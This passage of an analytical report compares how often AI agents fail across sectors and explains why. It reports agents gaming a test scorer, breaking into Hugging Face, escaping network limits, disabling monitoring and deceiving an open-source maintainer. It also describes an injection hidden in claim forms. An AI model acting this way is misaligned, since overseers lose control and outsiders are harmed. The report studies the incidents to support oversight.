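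The 2026 guidance, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May, covers agents in any kind of system. The agencies advise organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. According to Cybersecurity Dive, they also want a person to approve actions for which an error would have serious consequences, such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records. The agent at PocketOS would have needed approval under the last item.

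In one of the guide's hypothetical cases, an organisation gives an agent broad access so that it can install security updates. A malicious insider asks it to apply an update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it, destroying evidence that investigators might need. The agencies recommend denying agents write access to logs. This is easy on a modern system but may be impossible on an old one where a single account controls everything.

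The guide recommends using agents only for low-risk tasks, but organisations that followed this advice would have little need for its safeguards on high-stakes actions. If agents already support mission-critical work, as the agencies say, some operators may have gone beyond the recommended limit. The limit looks more like a starting point than a permanent boundary, because the guide also recommends widening an agent's access in phases. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) similarly advised organisations to begin with lower-risk uses "before expanding autonomy, privileges and operational scope".

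The December guide is good evidence of what security agencies consider dangerous. Because it is voluntary, it is weaker evidence of what a small water company does when a supplier offers to automate its night shift.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is one of the best-documented failures of automation in a public agency. The error came from combining two sets of records that measured different things, and an AI agent could make the same mistake. The scheme applied fixed rules and used no agent, so it provides no evidence of how often agents fail.

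The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) examined how the government used the scheme to demand money back from people who had received welfare benefits. Their entitlement depended on their income in each fortnight, but the tax office's records usually covered a much longer period, often a full year. When the tax office's figure didn't match the income a recipient had reported, and the recipient didn't provide details, the system spread the tax office's figure evenly across the fortnights.

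Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost their job and claimed benefits for the second half. The system would spread that income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. It would then count A$1,000 of income in each fortnight on benefits, when the person had earned nothing, and calculate a debt.

Both records could be correct, so neither database would produce an error message. Before Robodebt, staff investigated mismatches and could ask employers for pay details. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

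When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, the judge put the unlawful debts at A$1.76 billion or more, raised against about 433,000 people, an average of around A$4,000 each. No single debt would count as serious harm under the definition used for comparing sectors, but the total clearly does. Failures in public agencies may often look like this, with one faulty step repeated across thousands of ordinary decisions.

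The scheme began in 2015, and the government did not stop relying on averaging alone until late 2019. Recipients had complained publicly by early 2017, and tribunal members began to overturn debts that year. But the tribunal did not publish those decisions, and the department did not appeal them, though an appeal would have led to a more public ruling. Many people detected the error, but the debts continued because nobody with the authority to stop the scheme did so. In the model of serious harm, *u* depends on that authority as much as on monitoring.

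An agent might have done better than fixed rules, for example by noticing that someone's wages stopped in December and asking for a payslip. Or it might have averaged the income and written a persuasive explanation. The outcome would have depended on the model, its instructions, and whether officials checked a sample of its decisions against real payslips before sending out demands.

### The FBI and NCSC warnings

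Two official warnings from late 2026 are about attackers' tools, not agents that utilities or public agencies run themselves. The warnings are evidence that the threat is growing, but they don't show that agents fail more often in these sectors.

On 5 December, the FBI warned in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) of AI-enabled campaigns since at least October against several critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement. The FBI calls AI "super intelligence" because of an executive order, as Skinner (2026) explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*. The FBI did not name the victims or attackers, but CISA said the same week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks that used automated AI tools against federal, state and local bodies and infrastructure organisations.

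Many of the attackers use ARTEX, an open-source agent framework for finding security weaknesses. In an earlier alert, reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), the FBI lists energy among the targeted sectors and says that some intruders went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. The December warning describes activity involving sign-in pages, human-resources software and email. These are office systems, so the warning is not evidence that attackers have reached pumps or power switches.

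British officials describe a similar threat. In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, posted on 24 November, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It found nothing new in the weaknesses involved and said that standard security practice could have prevented nearly all the attacks. The tools are also noisy, so they are easy to detect, although later versions may be stealthier.

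Three weeks earlier, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered software flaws. The two reports are compatible if attackers are mainly using AI to find old mistakes, such as a forgotten key or an unprotected interface. Organisations with old systems would then be at greater risk, because they have had longer to accumulate such mistakes. In the NCSC's *Cyber chief*, a separate November announcement, officials blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving organisations exposed and warned of AI-powered attacks on UK critical infrastructure within two years.

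Attackers' tools can still make a deployer's own agents fail more often by helping intruders compromise them. In an earlier assessment of threats up to 2027, the NCSC judged that building AI into critical national infrastructure almost certainly gives attackers more to exploit. In one passage of its warning, the FBI also says that an organisation's internal AI system, if it reads untrusted material such as emails, invoices or customer requests, must be designed so that it cannot make payments, change records or alter settings without human validation.

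That rule is demanding for a benefits office because nearly every claim comes from outside. An agent could read a claim and draft a decision but could not update the claimant's record without a clerk's approval. Much of the saving from automation would disappear, and the clerks would be prone to approval fatigue. The rule would still block the simplest attack, in which an attacker hides instructions in a claim form for the agent to change someone's bank details.

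The FBI recommends automatically revoking stolen credentials and isolating affected systems, without waiting for approval, because AI-driven attacks move faster than people do. Staff can usually reverse a mistaken isolation on an office network, but cutting off the wrong controller at a water plant could interrupt the supply. CISA's advice to preserve manual operation therefore matters for defence as well.

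### Why so few failures are known

Operators' caution is one possible explanation. If they keep agents on business networks and leave physical control to conventional automation, then *A*, the number of consequential actions, is close to zero for the most dangerous kinds. The agencies' description of where language models typically work supports this. Some operators may also keep agents away from physical control only because it is hard to connect one to a 30-year-old controller.

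The other possibility is that agents fail and nobody finds out. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents can act faster than people can monitor them, that their tools may operate outside the monitored system, and that their logs can be too long and repetitive to reveal much. Weak logging on the old system makes failures even harder to detect. These are reasons to expect hidden failures, but no one has shown how many there are. Public explanations of outages may not reveal them either. In the weeks before the FBI's warning, officials attributed most of the disruptions at US agencies to technical issues, a description too broad to show whether an agent was involved.

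Caution is the better explanation for the lack of known agent failures in physical control. People notice when the power or water goes off, and a long outage usually leads to an investigation. Investigators could miss an agent's part in it, especially if the agent used an employee's login, but they would have to miss it repeatedly for such failures to be common and still unknown. The lack of known cases is therefore fairly good evidence that agents have not caused many major disruptions. It is much weaker evidence that near misses are rare, since an operator may quietly correct a wrong setting.

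For records and benefits, the lack of known cases means much less. A wrongly refused claimant may assume the decision was correct, or may appeal without learning that an agent made it. Robodebt went on for years even though it led to complaints and tribunal rulings. To find out how often agents make such errors, an agency would have to take a random sample of their decisions, including ones nobody had challenged, and check them against the original documents.

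## AI developers and evaluators: agents that attacked outside systems

Utilities mostly keep agents away from dangerous equipment, but AI developers give agents hacking tasks to learn what a new model could do if someone misused it. Some of these agents are more capable than any on sale. They may run for days with nobody watching, and testers often switch off the usual safeguards. In July 2026, agents in two such tests attacked outside systems, although nobody had told them to. OpenAI ran one test, and AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, ran the other.

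Few rules are specific to this sector. OpenAI (2026) says it is adapting to two, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the unreleased model that did most of the hacking. Developers have no equivalent of a bank examiner, so they largely decide for themselves how much freedom to give an agent in a test.

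### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on these tasks from 7 July, without giving them access to the internet or to each other.

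The most detailed account of the agents' behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR's team of three spent six days at OpenAI analysing about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

1. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task began leaving messages for other agents in a shared store of software packages.
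2. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work, much of which aimed to fool the test's automatic scorer.
3. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet and shared them.
4. On 11 July, agents got into Hugging Face's systems. About 700 joined the attack.
5. Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped running, for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day.

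The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. METR used AI to classify the reasons that 100 agents gave when they joined the attack at its busiest hour. It found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of other attempts, so at least 86 wanted both. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) emphasizes the search for solutions more, but in both accounts the agents were trying to get a passing score.

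The agents gained nothing by attacking outside systems, because they could have passed the test without doing so. They had already worked out how to produce the correct flags, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this.

Impossible tasks played a large part. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. OpenAI also found that an earlier training run had rewarded agents for some similar kinds of cheating.

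Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task or unethical but joined anyway, while a few refused. Of the 533 agents that had used the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part. One agent had doubts about running unauthorised code at Hugging Face, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Similarly, in Vaid's experiments, agents that rarely cheated alone did so after seeing others cheat.

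METR's investigation had limits. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information, although METR says it disclosed any important removals. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and about 5% of the attacking agents ran on that model. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but could not rule them out.

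### The damage and the missed warnings

In its technical report, OpenAI says agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one. They also downloaded four private code repositories and gained access to production credentials and limited internal data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform. Some agents later broke into part of OpenAI's own research network.

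On this evidence, the attack did not cause serious harm. Nobody was hurt, no essential service stopped and the known loss of data was limited. But other companies download models from Hugging Face and build products with them, so agents with a different aim might have used the same access to do far more damage.

OpenAI missed several chances to prevent the attack. In late May, an internal team saw agents using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. An alert on 27 June led staff to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that the run could continue. In early July, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken over the package store. It rebuilt the store and resumed testing on 7 July. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect its own agents to it until 20 July.

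OpenAI already had software that monitors agents' written reasoning, but it was not running on these tests. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That probably overstates how well the monitor would have worked at the time, because OpenAI has since improved it using what it learned from this attack. Even a good monitor lowers *u* only if staff act on its alerts, and in June they had let the test continue.

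### The AISI incident

AISI's agents were trying to solve challenges on simulated computer networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, seven models made 122 attempts, and in 10 of those attempts an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
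| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions also belonged to a single sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent. A gap this large between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would be unlikely to arise by chance in independent runs, but chance is a more plausible explanation here.

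That agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. The agent seems to have mistakenly believed the project was connected to its task, according to AISI's technical report (quoted in Willison, 2026). It invented people to vouch for the code, but the project's maintainer rejected it. A suspicious member of the public opened the code in an isolated environment, which the agent could briefly control. AISI found no real-world harm, but says that in several cases only people's vigilance prevented it.

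The agent was trying to complete the challenge. In some runs, a faulty prompt led agents to conclude that no permitted solution existed, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI doesn't know how far the agent understood that its targets were real.

### Misaligned agents or unusual tests

The two tests differed from ordinary deployment, and from each other:

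| | OpenAI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Blocked, but agents found a way out | Allowed on purpose |
| Filters against hacking | Off | Off |
| Limits in the instructions | Use only the specified weakness | No specific ban on deceiving people online |
| Monitoring designed for the test | Not running | None |

Some experts attribute most of what happened to the tests themselves. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Willison finds AISI's result unsurprising because the test had an open internet connection and disabled filters. This argument explains AISI's result better than OpenAI's, since OpenAI's agents had a narrow task and broke out of their test environment to attack an uninvolved company.

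OpenAI has some evidence that safeguards reduce attacks. When it repeated ExploitGym tests with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. That may not be enough for heavy use. If one test run in 50 led to an attack, a hundredfold reduction would still leave 200 attacks in a million runs. Hundreds of agents can also use what one agent discovers, as happened with the shared credentials in July.

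The Hugging Face agents fit the definition of misaligned agents. OpenAI wanted to measure hacking skill within set limits, and the agents tried to get a passing score in ways that many of them had described as out of bounds. The definition doesn't require an intent to cause damage, and a Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The agents' written reasoning may not fully reflect what drove them, but their actions are hard to explain as a misreading of the task.

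The break-in is therefore the clearest public case of misaligned agents harming an outsider, even though an unusual test made it possible. The AISI incident is a less clear case, because the agent may have misunderstood its situation and nobody had specifically forbidden what it did. But its attempts to deceive the maintainer went well beyond what AISI wanted.

These conditions would be strange at a bank but are normal in AI development. AISI says that testers commonly allow internet access and switch off filters. Similar incidents have occurred elsewhere. Scientific American reports that a Meta model hacked another company after a testing error gave it internet access. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, says the incidents had different causes but in each case nobody was monitoring the agents properly. The incidents count as failures of the AI development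 sector, but they are a poor guide to how often the same models would attack outside systems during ordinary tasks such as booking appointments.

### OpenAI's pauses and new safeguards

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training in August and moved staff to safety work. The company also put its largest planned run of reinforcement learning on hold, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Reinforcement learning rewards a model for completing tasks, so the model can learn to cheat if cheating earns the reward.

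OpenAI paused training a second time after an escape on 20 September. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that an agent with a search task got around its network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. Monitoring software raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received the alert three minutes later. That was far quicker than in July, but the kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI had also disclosed that agents accessed government websites without authorisation, according to Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026).

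While training was paused, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent, a trait that had contributed to the July attack, and OpenAI was not satisfied with its control of unauthorised behaviour. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's test. The extra safety work may have helped, but one test isn't enough to show that it did.

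In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, OpenAI argued that developers should have to document a training run's safety before continuing it. On 18 November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which covers research, use by its own staff and public release. Models now train without internet access. If monitoring detects that one has reached the internet, the job stops automatically, and staff can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) adds that OpenAI monitors all internal use of models that have tools and accepts that isolated environments alone cannot contain its most capable models.

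Thirty-five seconds would be fast enough to interrupt an attack that lasts for days, but not a deletion like the one at PocketOS, which took nine seconds. The 35-second count also starts only when the order to stop is given. In September, up to 18 minutes passed before a person received the alert, so faster detection would probably reduce *u* more than a faster switch. The automatic stop helps because it does not wait for a person, but it works only on actions that the monitor recognises.

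### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses the company of misleading the public and of creating a "public nuisance" by developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Bonta wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from those practices. OpenAI replied that California is singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

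Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reports that Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The warnings in May and June support that view. Other labs' incidents support OpenAI's point that the problem is widespread, but they don't explain why the company let the June test continue.

The complaint also mentions OpenAI's finding that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If those agents were doing ordinary work for staff, misbehaviour at OpenAI extended beyond hacking tests.

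### Whether developers look worse because they are watched

Developers probably look worse than other deployers because they and outside researchers examine their agents more closely. They can keep full transcripts and search them later. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies and wants developers to log them systematically. AISI published a detailed account of its own failure. A hospital or bank that never reviews its agents' transcripts could miss similar behaviour.

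Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its past cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents in which models reached real outside systems, according to 北京商报. Two affected companies had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. Without the review, these incidents would be missing from any count of agent failures.

The review also reports the total number of runs, which is rare. It found three incidents in 141,000 runs, or about one in 47,000, whereas agents misbehaved in one in 12 of AISI's runs. The two rates aren't directly comparable, since AISI gave its agents internet access, while Anthropic's escaped because of faulty network settings that may have affected only a few runs. A fair comparison would count only runs in which an agent could reach outside systems.

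The developers' record is also incomplete, despite scrutiny. In *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, Smalley (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing but withheld details. The number of test runs and the severity of most of these incidents are not public, so the figure can't be converted into a failure rate or compared with another sector's.

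The detection effect explains less about the Hugging Face attack, because Hugging Face noticed the break-in and announced it before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. But the effect could still have changed how people classified the incident. In its first announcement, Hugging Face blamed an autonomous AI agent system without saying whose it was. It had found traces of an OpenAI server and might eventually have identified the source. If neither company had made the connection, people compiling incident lists would probably have recorded a criminal attack on Hugging Face instead of a failure by OpenAI's agents.

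## How far the four differences explain failure rates

The four differences explain how serious a failure is better than they explain how often agents fail. Each rating in the table is a judgement based on the cases, and the rollback rates come from Sinch's survey.

| Deployer | Data sensitivity | Legacy integration | Regulatory pressure | Tolerance for autonomy | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
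| Software companies | Medium: depends on what their customers store | Low: mostly recent systems | Low: no sector supervisor | High: experienced users often stop approving each action | Two deleted databases; 66% rollback rate in technology |
| Customer service | Medium: contact details, plus passwords that customers paste in | Low: mostly cloud software | Medium: privacy law and the rules of the deployer's own industry | High: agents answer customers directly | Drift breach; 74% rollback rate across industries |
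| Hospitals and health insurers | High: medical records | High: record systems exchange data poorly | High: privacy, licensing and insurance rules | Low: a clinician approves most actions | 75% rollback rate; no serious harm reported early in Utah's pilot |
| Banks and crypto traders | High: accounts and payments | Medium at banks, where old code can stay in live systems; low in crypto | High for banks, low for crypto | Low for most bank agents, high for crypto agents | 69% rollback rate in finance; three crypto agents lost tokens |
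| Utilities and public agencies | High: a changed setting or benefit record can do great damage | High: some equipment is decades old | Medium: public law applies, but guidance on agents is voluntary | Low: agents mostly do office work | Few public cases; no rollback rate |
| AI developers and evaluators | High: unreleased models and credentials | Low: purpose-built test systems | Low: few specific rules | Very high: tests can run for days unwatched | Attack on Hugging Face; 19 unsanctioned actions in AISI's tests |

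Most of the well-documented failures happened at AI developers, software companies and crypto traders. These deployers give agents the most freedom, face the least regulation and have the fewest old systems. Six kinds of deployer are too few to tell which of these three things matters.

### Data sensitivity

The best figures on what sensitive data costs cover breaches of all kinds, most of which don't involve agents. For *Cost of a Data Breach* (2026), IBM paid the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, to study 602 organisations that had a breach between March 2025 and February 2026. The technology and industrial figures here come from eSecurity Planet's *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026).

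| Industry | Average cost of a breach |
|---|---|
| Healthcare | $6.64 million |
| Financial services | $6.29 million |
| Technology | $5.50 million |
| Industrial | $5.50 million |
| Energy | $5.2 million |
| All 17 industries | $4.99 million |

Breaches in healthcare cost about a third more than the average. Every organisation in the study had already had a breach, so these figures measure the cost of a breach but not its likelihood. They can help estimate *s* in the model of serious harm, but not *p*.

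The causes of the breaches give a hint about *p*. If sensitive records attracted many more attackers, attacks should cause a much larger share of breaches in healthcare than in other sectors. IBM's *2026 CODB Industry Deck Healthcare* (2026) attributes 59% of healthcare breaches to malicious attacks, 21% to human error and 20% to IT failures. The split across all industries was nearly the same, at 55%, 23% and 22%, and the small difference could be chance. According to HIPAA Guide's *U.S. Data Breach Costs Reach All Time High* (2025), only 2% of the previous year's sample, or about 12 organisations, came from healthcare. Even with 60 organisations, the margin of error on the 59% would be about 12 points.

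The cost ranking is less stable than healthcare's 13 years in first place suggest. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) gives the previous year's figures as $7.42 million for healthcare and $5.56 million for finance. Healthcare's lead over finance therefore shrank from $1.86 million to $0.35 million in one year, although medical records did not become less sensitive. Country affects cost more than industry does. An average breach in the United States cost $11.5 million, more than twice the global figure, and in Canada the costliest sector was energy, according to a separate release from IBM (2026).

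Healthcare breaches may also cost more partly because they take longer to find and contain, at 292 days on average compared with 247 days overall. Breaches that lasted more than 200 days cost $5.65 million on average, and shorter ones cost $4.32 million. A hospital that takes longer to notice a theft has a higher *u*, whatever kind of data is stolen.

Sinch found that 27% of financial firms had rolled back AI agents because of leaks of customer data. The figure across all industries, apparently counted in the same way, was 31%. Finance has some of the most sensitive data, yet its rate was slightly lower, though the difference is within the margin of error. Banks may be protecting the data by giving agents less of it. Sensitivity probably makes failures more expensive, but there is little sign that it makes them more frequent.

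### Legacy integration

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on old systems. It draws on interviews with 20 teams that had built agents and a survey of 306 practitioners, both conducted between April and November 2025. Of the practitioners surveyed, 86 described a system in production or pilot use.

In five of the 20 cases, connecting the agent to old systems with existing security and compliance requirements limited what it could do or where the company could use it. The five agents handled human resources, communication services, software development, cloud engineering and the diagnosis of system outages. Three of the five did software work, so legacy integration is a problem there as well as in hospitals and utilities. An agent that prepares insurance approvals for clinicians is not among the five, although it might be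 expected to struggle with old records.

Teams often dealt with risk by limiting what the agent could do. Six allowed it only to read data, so an agent investigating an outage could propose a repair, but an engineer had to carry it out. Three kept it in a sandbox, a copy isolated from live systems. One put a layer of simplified commands between the agent and the production tools. Another gave the agent the same permissions as the person using it, but the agent could get around them when tools and documents had conflicting permissions.

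Narrowing can lower the failure rate even if the agent doesn't improve at anything. Suppose an office receives 1,000 requests, of which 800 are simple and 200 need information from an old database. The agent fails on 2% of the simple requests and 20% of the others:

- **agent handles everything:** 16 + 40 = 56 failures in 1,000 requests, or 5.6%
- **agent has no access to the old database:** 16 failures in 800 requests, or 2%

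Staff now handle the 200 difficult requests, and their mistakes don't count as agent failures. An office with worse technology could therefore report a lower failure rate than one that has connected its agent to everything. The silent faults in OccuBench are evidence for the opposite effect, because agents with access to bad data failed more often. Which effect is larger will vary by deployer.

Pan and colleagues' survey suggests that narrow jobs are common. Of 60 systems, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and 47% for fewer than five. Still, of the roughly 29 people who answered a question about confidential data, 69% said their agents retrieved it. The margin of error is around 17 points, but access to confidential data is unlikely to explain large differences between sectors, because most agents have it.

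The study can show how teams limit agents, but it didn't measure failure rates, so it can't show how many failures those limits prevent. It covered mainly agents that had reached users, so it mostly left out those abandoned earlier. Many participants also came from the researchers' professional networks. The figures are at least a year old, and some teams may have allowed more steps since newer models came out.

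Other evidence on old systems is thin. Sinch's product chief, Daniel Morris, blames rollbacks on "data, workflows, integrations, and edge cases" rather than on policy, which fits the legacy explanation but also favours what Sinch sells. Baker Donelson, a law firm, notes that 30% of breaches involved data on an organisation's own premises, up from 20% two years earlier. It takes this as a sign that legacy systems are vulnerable, but data kept on premises can be on new servers.

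### Regulatory pressure

People often blame agent failures on compliance burdens. Rules do give an agent more ways to be wrong, and they can force a company to withdraw an agent that an unregulated firm would keep.

Sinch rejects the claim. Healthcare was similar to other industries on all 19 of Sinch's measures of compliance and privacy, and its rollback rate was only a point above average. The rate in finance was five points below average. Pan and colleagues' survey is also evidence against the claim. 38% of respondents ranked technical performance as the main difficulty in building agents and 17% ranked compliance and user trust first, although only 29 people answered.

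This is harder to reconcile with Sinch's account of France, which links the country's 90% rollback rate to enforcement by the French data protection authority. If enforcement can raise the rollback rate in France, it could do so in a regulated industry too, so something else must be keeping the rate down in finance.

Selection may explain some of the difference in failure rates, because the agents a sector launches are not a random sample of those it could have launched. Imagine two sectors that each plan 100 agents, 50 of them simple, with a 10% chance of failing within a year, and 50 difficult, with a 40% chance. The unregulated sector launches them all and can expect 25 failures, or 25%. In the regulated sector, lawyers and risk managers approve 45 simple agents and 15 difficult ones, so it can expect 10.5 failures among 60 agents, or 17.5%. The regulated sector has a lower failure rate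 because it launched a smaller share of difficult agents, even though its rules made no agent safer.

There are signs of this in finance, where almost a third of leaders told Sinch that compliance and legal concerns were the main obstacle to deployment. But selection would hardly change the rates if it worked mainly by keeping whole firms out. About 55% of healthcare organisations had a live agent, compared with 62% overall. If healthcare had reached 62% and every extra firm had rolled back its agent, the sector's rollback rate would have risen only from 75% to about 78%. The change would be smaller in finance, where 61% had a live agent.

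Selection could have a larger effect within each firm if, for example, a bank launches its three safest agents and shelves the rest, but Sinch didn't count shelved agents. The agents that financial firms do launch aren't obviously safe, though. Fraud prevention was a priority for 43% of financial firms, more than in any other industry, and identity checks were a priority for 33%.

McKinsey's surveys also cast some doubt on the idea that regulated sectors hold back from using agents. In 2025, healthcare was among the three industries where respondents most often reported using agents, according to McKinsey's *Agentic AI advances*. In the 2026 survey, technology led, along with media and telecommunications (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). This may not reflect a real decline for healthcare, because only 52 respondents to the relevant question worked for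 healthcare payers or providers, and a share of 14% in a group that small has a margin of error of about 9 points.

Regulation can therefore lower the reported failure rate by keeping risky agents out and raise it by forcing companies to withdraw agents they have launched. A middling rate, like that of finance, may result from two large effects that offset each other or from two small ones.

### Tolerance for autonomy

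The best argument that tolerance for autonomy helps explain failure rates is that an agent that can only draft commands can't delete a database, and one that can only propose a transfer can't give away its tokens. In the Replit, PocketOS and Lobstar Wilde incidents, a person who read and understood the harmful action beforehand could have stopped it. The Drift breach is the main exception, because the attackers bypassed the agent and its supervisors.

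Incident lists offer weaker statistical support than they seem to, because the rise in harm with autonomy disappeared when Kumar and colleagues gave every group the same mix of record types. Deployers that allow more autonomy may also run more actions and choose harder work. If so, their agents would cause more incidents even if each action were no riskier.

No existing incident list can separate these effects by sector. Kumar and colleagues compared the main lists and found that the AIAAIC repository records the sector but not how an agent acted, while the AI Incident Database makes assessing autonomy optional. Their own registry requires each entry to give the agent's level of autonomy, its tools and the outcome of any safeguard, but not the deployer's industry.

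The way researchers search for incidents adds another bias. Wang and colleagues searched 3,754 records and retrieved 979, partly by looking for 98 named agent products and for "agent" or "bot" in titles. They kept 695 after removing duplicates and records that didn't fit their criteria. A search like this finds a famous chatbot easily but could miss an agent that a benefits office built for itself, particularly if the press called its failure a computer error.

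Limits on autonomy also work better against some failures than others. Pan and colleagues found that agents dealing with people outside the organization had especially restricted workflows, with fixed sequences of actions and mandatory approval at critical steps. Yet leaks were the most common reason for withdrawing the customer-facing agents in Sinch's survey. The two samples may differ, but step limits wouldn't prevent leaks, because an agent can disclose a customer's address in its first message.

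The same amount of human review also does not make every agent equally safe. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 agents on 750 audits of patient records. One question was whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. The agent gave a verdict and a confidence level, and a policy determined which verdicts went to a clinician.

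| Agent | Correct without help | Cases a clinician must review to reach 76% reliability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% |
| Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% |

The agents were almost equally accurate without review, but GPT-5.4 needed about a third more review to reach the 76% target, presumably because its stated confidence predicted its mistakes less well. If two hospitals use different agents and both send 30% of cases to a clinician, one may meet the target and the other miss it. The target is also far below what most hospitals would want from a finished audit.

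Tolerance for autonomy is the most likely of the four differences to explain unsanctioned actions, because it determines which mistakes can take effect before anyone sees them. This explanation is based on how the failures happened. Nobody has measured how much of the gap between sectors tolerance for autonomy accounts for.

### Professional services

Professional services had the highest rollback rate in Sinch's survey, 85%, and none of the four differences explains it well. Law, accounting and consulting firms hold sensitive files, but so do hospitals, where the rate was 75%. Regulation varies within the sector, from strict for auditors to light for consultants. Sinch offers no reason for the rate in its chapter on rollbacks, and it didn't compare how much autonomy each industry gives its agents.

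Geography can't easily explain it either, since even the highest regional average was 83%. A sample with a great many French firms could reach 85%, or the true rate could be a few points below the survey's.

Clients may explain the high failure rate. A consultancy whose agent works for 40 clients has 40 organisations that can object to it, and one complaint might be enough to have it switched off, whereas a shop's customers rarely have that power. This is a guess, but it could easily be tested by asking who demanded each withdrawal. If it is right, the high rate reflects clients' power to stop an agent and is partly a sign of good control.

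### Rival explanations

Sectors also differ in other ways that could produce the same failure rates, most obviously in how much they use agents. Technology companies lead in agent use in Tinkoff and colleagues' survey. That fits the many public incidents in software, but not Sinch's ranking, in which technology had the lowest rollback rate. Size may matter too, because 40% of organisations with at least $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of agents beyond pilots, compared with 22% of smaller ones.

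Model choice could matter more than any of the four differences, given that cheating rates in Gray Swan's test ranged from under 1% to over 60% across models. But model choice also partly depends on those differences. Of Pan and colleagues' 20 teams, 17 used closed models from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. The other three chose open models because of cost or because rules prevented them from sharing sensitive data. Another team kept old models running because newer ones broke its workflows. In such cases, data rules or old software determine the model, which then affects the failure rate. An analyst who adjusted for the model would therefore mistakenly remove part of the effect of regulation.

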